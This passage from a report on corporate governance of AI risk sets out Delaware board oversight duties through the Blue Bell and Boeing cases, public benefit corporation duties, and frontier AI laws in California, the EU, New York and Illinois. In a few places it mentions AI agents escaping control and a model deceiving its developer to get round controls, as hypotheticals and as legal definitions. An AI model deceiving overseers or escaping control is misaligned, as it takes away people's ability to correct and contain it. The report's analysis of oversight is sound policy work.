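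In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three customers had died. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for the company, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings, but the minutes contained no sign that they had passed these on to the board.

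Two years later a Delaware judge, Zurn (2021), applied the same reasoning to Boeing in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. At that stage of a case the judge takes the shareholders' detailed allegations as true. They alleged that Boeing's board had five committees, none of which oversaw aircraft safety. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, nobody asked how its larger engines would affect safety, according to three people at the meeting. An internal Safety Review Board handled employees' concerns but had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a factory manager wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, and the board never heard about it.

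After the second crash, a Boeing director recalled in an email that board meetings at the medical device company Medtronic had begun with product safety, before financial results. Zurn treated this as evidence that Boeing's directors knew what they should have been doing. Boeing settled the case for $237.5 million and agreed to extensive changes to its board.

### Minutes as evidence

The shareholders built much of their case from Boeing's board papers, which Delaware law had let them inspect before they sued. Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights the judge's view that she could infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". If the papers contain no discussion of safety, a court may assume that the board never discussed it. In another note on the ruling, Weil Gotshal reminded directors to keep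 records of their oversight that they could give to shareholders.

The papers showed in unusual detail how the board used its time. The directors' first call about the first crash came 25 days later, and attendance was optional. The Audit Committee discussed the crash in parts of five-minute slots, and those discussions covered supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. The public has nothing this detailed about any AI company's board. If shareholders bring a similar case against OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors, the board papers may show how much time the directors spent on loss of control.

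Good records can also protect directors. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and a judge dismissed the case in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

| | Around the first 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Around the door-plug accident, January 2024 |
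|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular item | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports to directors | When management chose | Regular reports on risks and incidents |
| First meeting or call after the accident | Optional call after 25 days | Committee meeting within a day |
| Result in court | Claim went ahead; settled for $237.5 million | Claim dismissed |

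The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own papers. One of the more worrying warnings was that employees had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023 management told directors that the problem was no better than in 2021, despite new training and other measures. Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers were working on the problem and had not reported anything that required the board to step in. Directors who receive regular reports and let managers try to fix problems are therefore fairly safe from liability, even if the fixes fail.

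She also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over the risks of its ordinary business. She quoted a 2022 decision noting that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

This distinction matters for AI because much of what could go wrong with a future model breaks no specific rule until it happens. A board could argue that how much to spend on studying loss of control is a business judgement. That argument is weaker where a statute covers the danger, so the new AI laws may strengthen the Delaware duty as well as add duties of their own. However, neither Boeing ruling concerned AI, and a court might rule differently in an AI case.

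If an AI company's agents escaped and did damage that cost its shareholders billions, directors who had never put loss of control on their agenda would be in roughly the position of Boeing's directors in 2018. If they had heard a ten-minute report on it every quarter, they would be closer to the position of Boeing's directors in 2024, even if ten minutes was far too little. The duty also protects the company and its shareholders, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that it harms the company. Courts become involved after the loss, which makes the duty poorly suited to irreversible catastrophes.

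### The duty to balance interests

The directors of OpenAI's business and Anthropic must also balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public purpose. Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but no court there had ruled on the duties their directors owe until July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco.

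The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. When MPower ran short of cash in 2025, two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its shares, offered money on terms that could raise their stake to 85%. A committee of three independent directors accepted the offer. Other shareholders sued, arguing among other things that nobody had searched seriously for a better one.

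As Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains, Delaware law protects a balancing decision that meets three conditions:

- The directors were informed.
- They were disinterested, meaning that they had no personal stake in the outcome.
- The decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court took this to rule out only waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would make it.

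The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and did not argue that the deal was waste. Their claim that the directors were uninformed covered only the search for a better price, which bears on shareholders' returns. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case because the shareholders alleged nothing about the other two interests. According to Morrison Foerster, a plaintiff has to show that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Taken literally, that test could protect a board that studied its sales forecasts thoroughly and never asked about the public, though a later court may well not go that far.

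The ruling establishes that directors of a public benefit corporation need not get the highest price when they sell control of it. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that these directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The law leaves the result of that balancing almost entirely to them. If Anthropic's directors learned that a new model could help design a biological weapon, the law would probably protect them equally whether they delayed the model for six months or released it the following week, as long as they had read the evidence and had no personal stake in the decision.

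The balancing duty therefore permits attention to long-term risk much more than it requires it. Its condition that directors be informed still gives them a selfish reason to ask for test results before they vote. The duty also stops directors from claiming, as some did in Rose's experiment, that the law requires them to put profit first. The mission-only rule in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general goes further.

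### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold may miss some dangerous models, because a developer that learns to train more efficiently can stay below it. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

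The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. This narrow definition is close to the long-term risk that boards can easily neglect, and a company can't satisfy the law by working on chatbots' effects on teenagers instead.

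Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and what "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the framework. The law does not specify who takes part in that review. A company could comply by assigning the whole process to its chief executive and describing this accurately, even if its board never discussed a model.

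The law is more specific about warnings from staff. Large developers must provide an anonymous way for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors "at least once each quarter", excluding any who are accused in the report.

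Boeing's Safety Review Board lacked this kind of link to the directors. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach Zico Kolter under his existing right to information. Once a warning is in directors' papers, their duty under Delaware law makes it riskier to ignore. A report that the company is breaching its own framework would be especially awkward, because such a breach is unlawful in California.

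But the rule has some gaps:

- Directors have to receive the reports, but the law doesn't require them to discuss or answer them.
- The reports go to the directors of the developer. If Google counts as the developer of Gemini, nothing in the law requires them to reach the board of its parent, Alphabet.
- A quarter is a long time in this industry. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the launch in much less.
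- The list of violations that carry a fine does not include failing to share staff reports with directors. Employees can sue under the same part of the law, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes these as lawsuits over retaliation, so it is unclear who would go to court over a missed report.

Companies also have to tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the definition covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident that hurt nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face, the clearest warning so far, might not have qualified.

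Each violation on the list carries a maximum fine of $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to pause at a stated threshold than a promise only to "consider" pausing. The law may therefore discourage companies from making the precise commitments that would be most useful to a board.

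### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to models or have a model recalled. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

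Commitment 8 of the code requires a company that signs it to say who oversees systemic risk, who manages it and who checks that the controls work, and to give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the results of the checks must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can decide who carries them out, such as an internal audit team. No other AI law or code discussed here addresses resources so explicitly, but "adequate" is vague. A company that gave its safety team 1% of its computing power could call that adequate, and the Commission would have to show why it was not.

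New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but the reports go to the state rather than to directors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections, so it does less to bring bad news to directors.

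Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. It includes California's whistleblower protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its internal reporting requirements as stronger than California's. These start on January 1, 2027. A year later, large developers will also have to hire an independent firm every year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety framework requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

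| Law | Who is covered | Starts | Maximum penalty | What it secures for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Information: staff concerns every quarter |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Clear responsibility, resources and information |
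| New York RAISE Act | Developers above $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Little directly; incident reports go to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in revenue | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Information: staff concerns and a yearly outside audit |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois penalties, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a minimum amount of board time or gives directors a new power to stop a release, so that power still has to come from a company's own documents.

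### Early signs of compliance

By December 2026, most visible evidence of compliance was documents. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away.

Starting January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will give only anonymous totals, and the original reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders may learn roughly how often staff raised concerns, but probably not at which company or whether its directors acted on them.

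### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of mandates like these worry that companies will produce the required documents and otherwise change nothing. The results from the Dodd-Frank banks and SaferAI's low scores for the safety frameworks support this concern. So does the Boeing case, where the records that cleared the directors in 2026 had not prevented the door plug from being left without its bolts. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all.

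The Illinois audit addresses this concern most directly. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. An outside auditor who compared safety approvals with access logs would test what the company did as well as what it wrote. The audit will still measure a company against its own framework, which may be weak, and the company will choose and pay the auditor. But the audit should catch a company that skips its own reviews.

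Paperwork can also change what directors do, and Boeing is the best example. In 2018 the board took more than three weeks to hold an optional call about a crash that had killed 189 people. In 2024 its safety committee met within a day of an accident in which nobody died, met twice more within a week and then sent members to inspect the factory. The shareholders' lawsuit was not the only cause of this change, since the board had set up an aircraft safety committee in April 2019, before they sued, and two fatal crashes would have frightened almost any board. But the settlement required regular reporting to directors, and a requirement is harder to drop once the fear has faded. AI companies' directors could adopt the same routine without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit.
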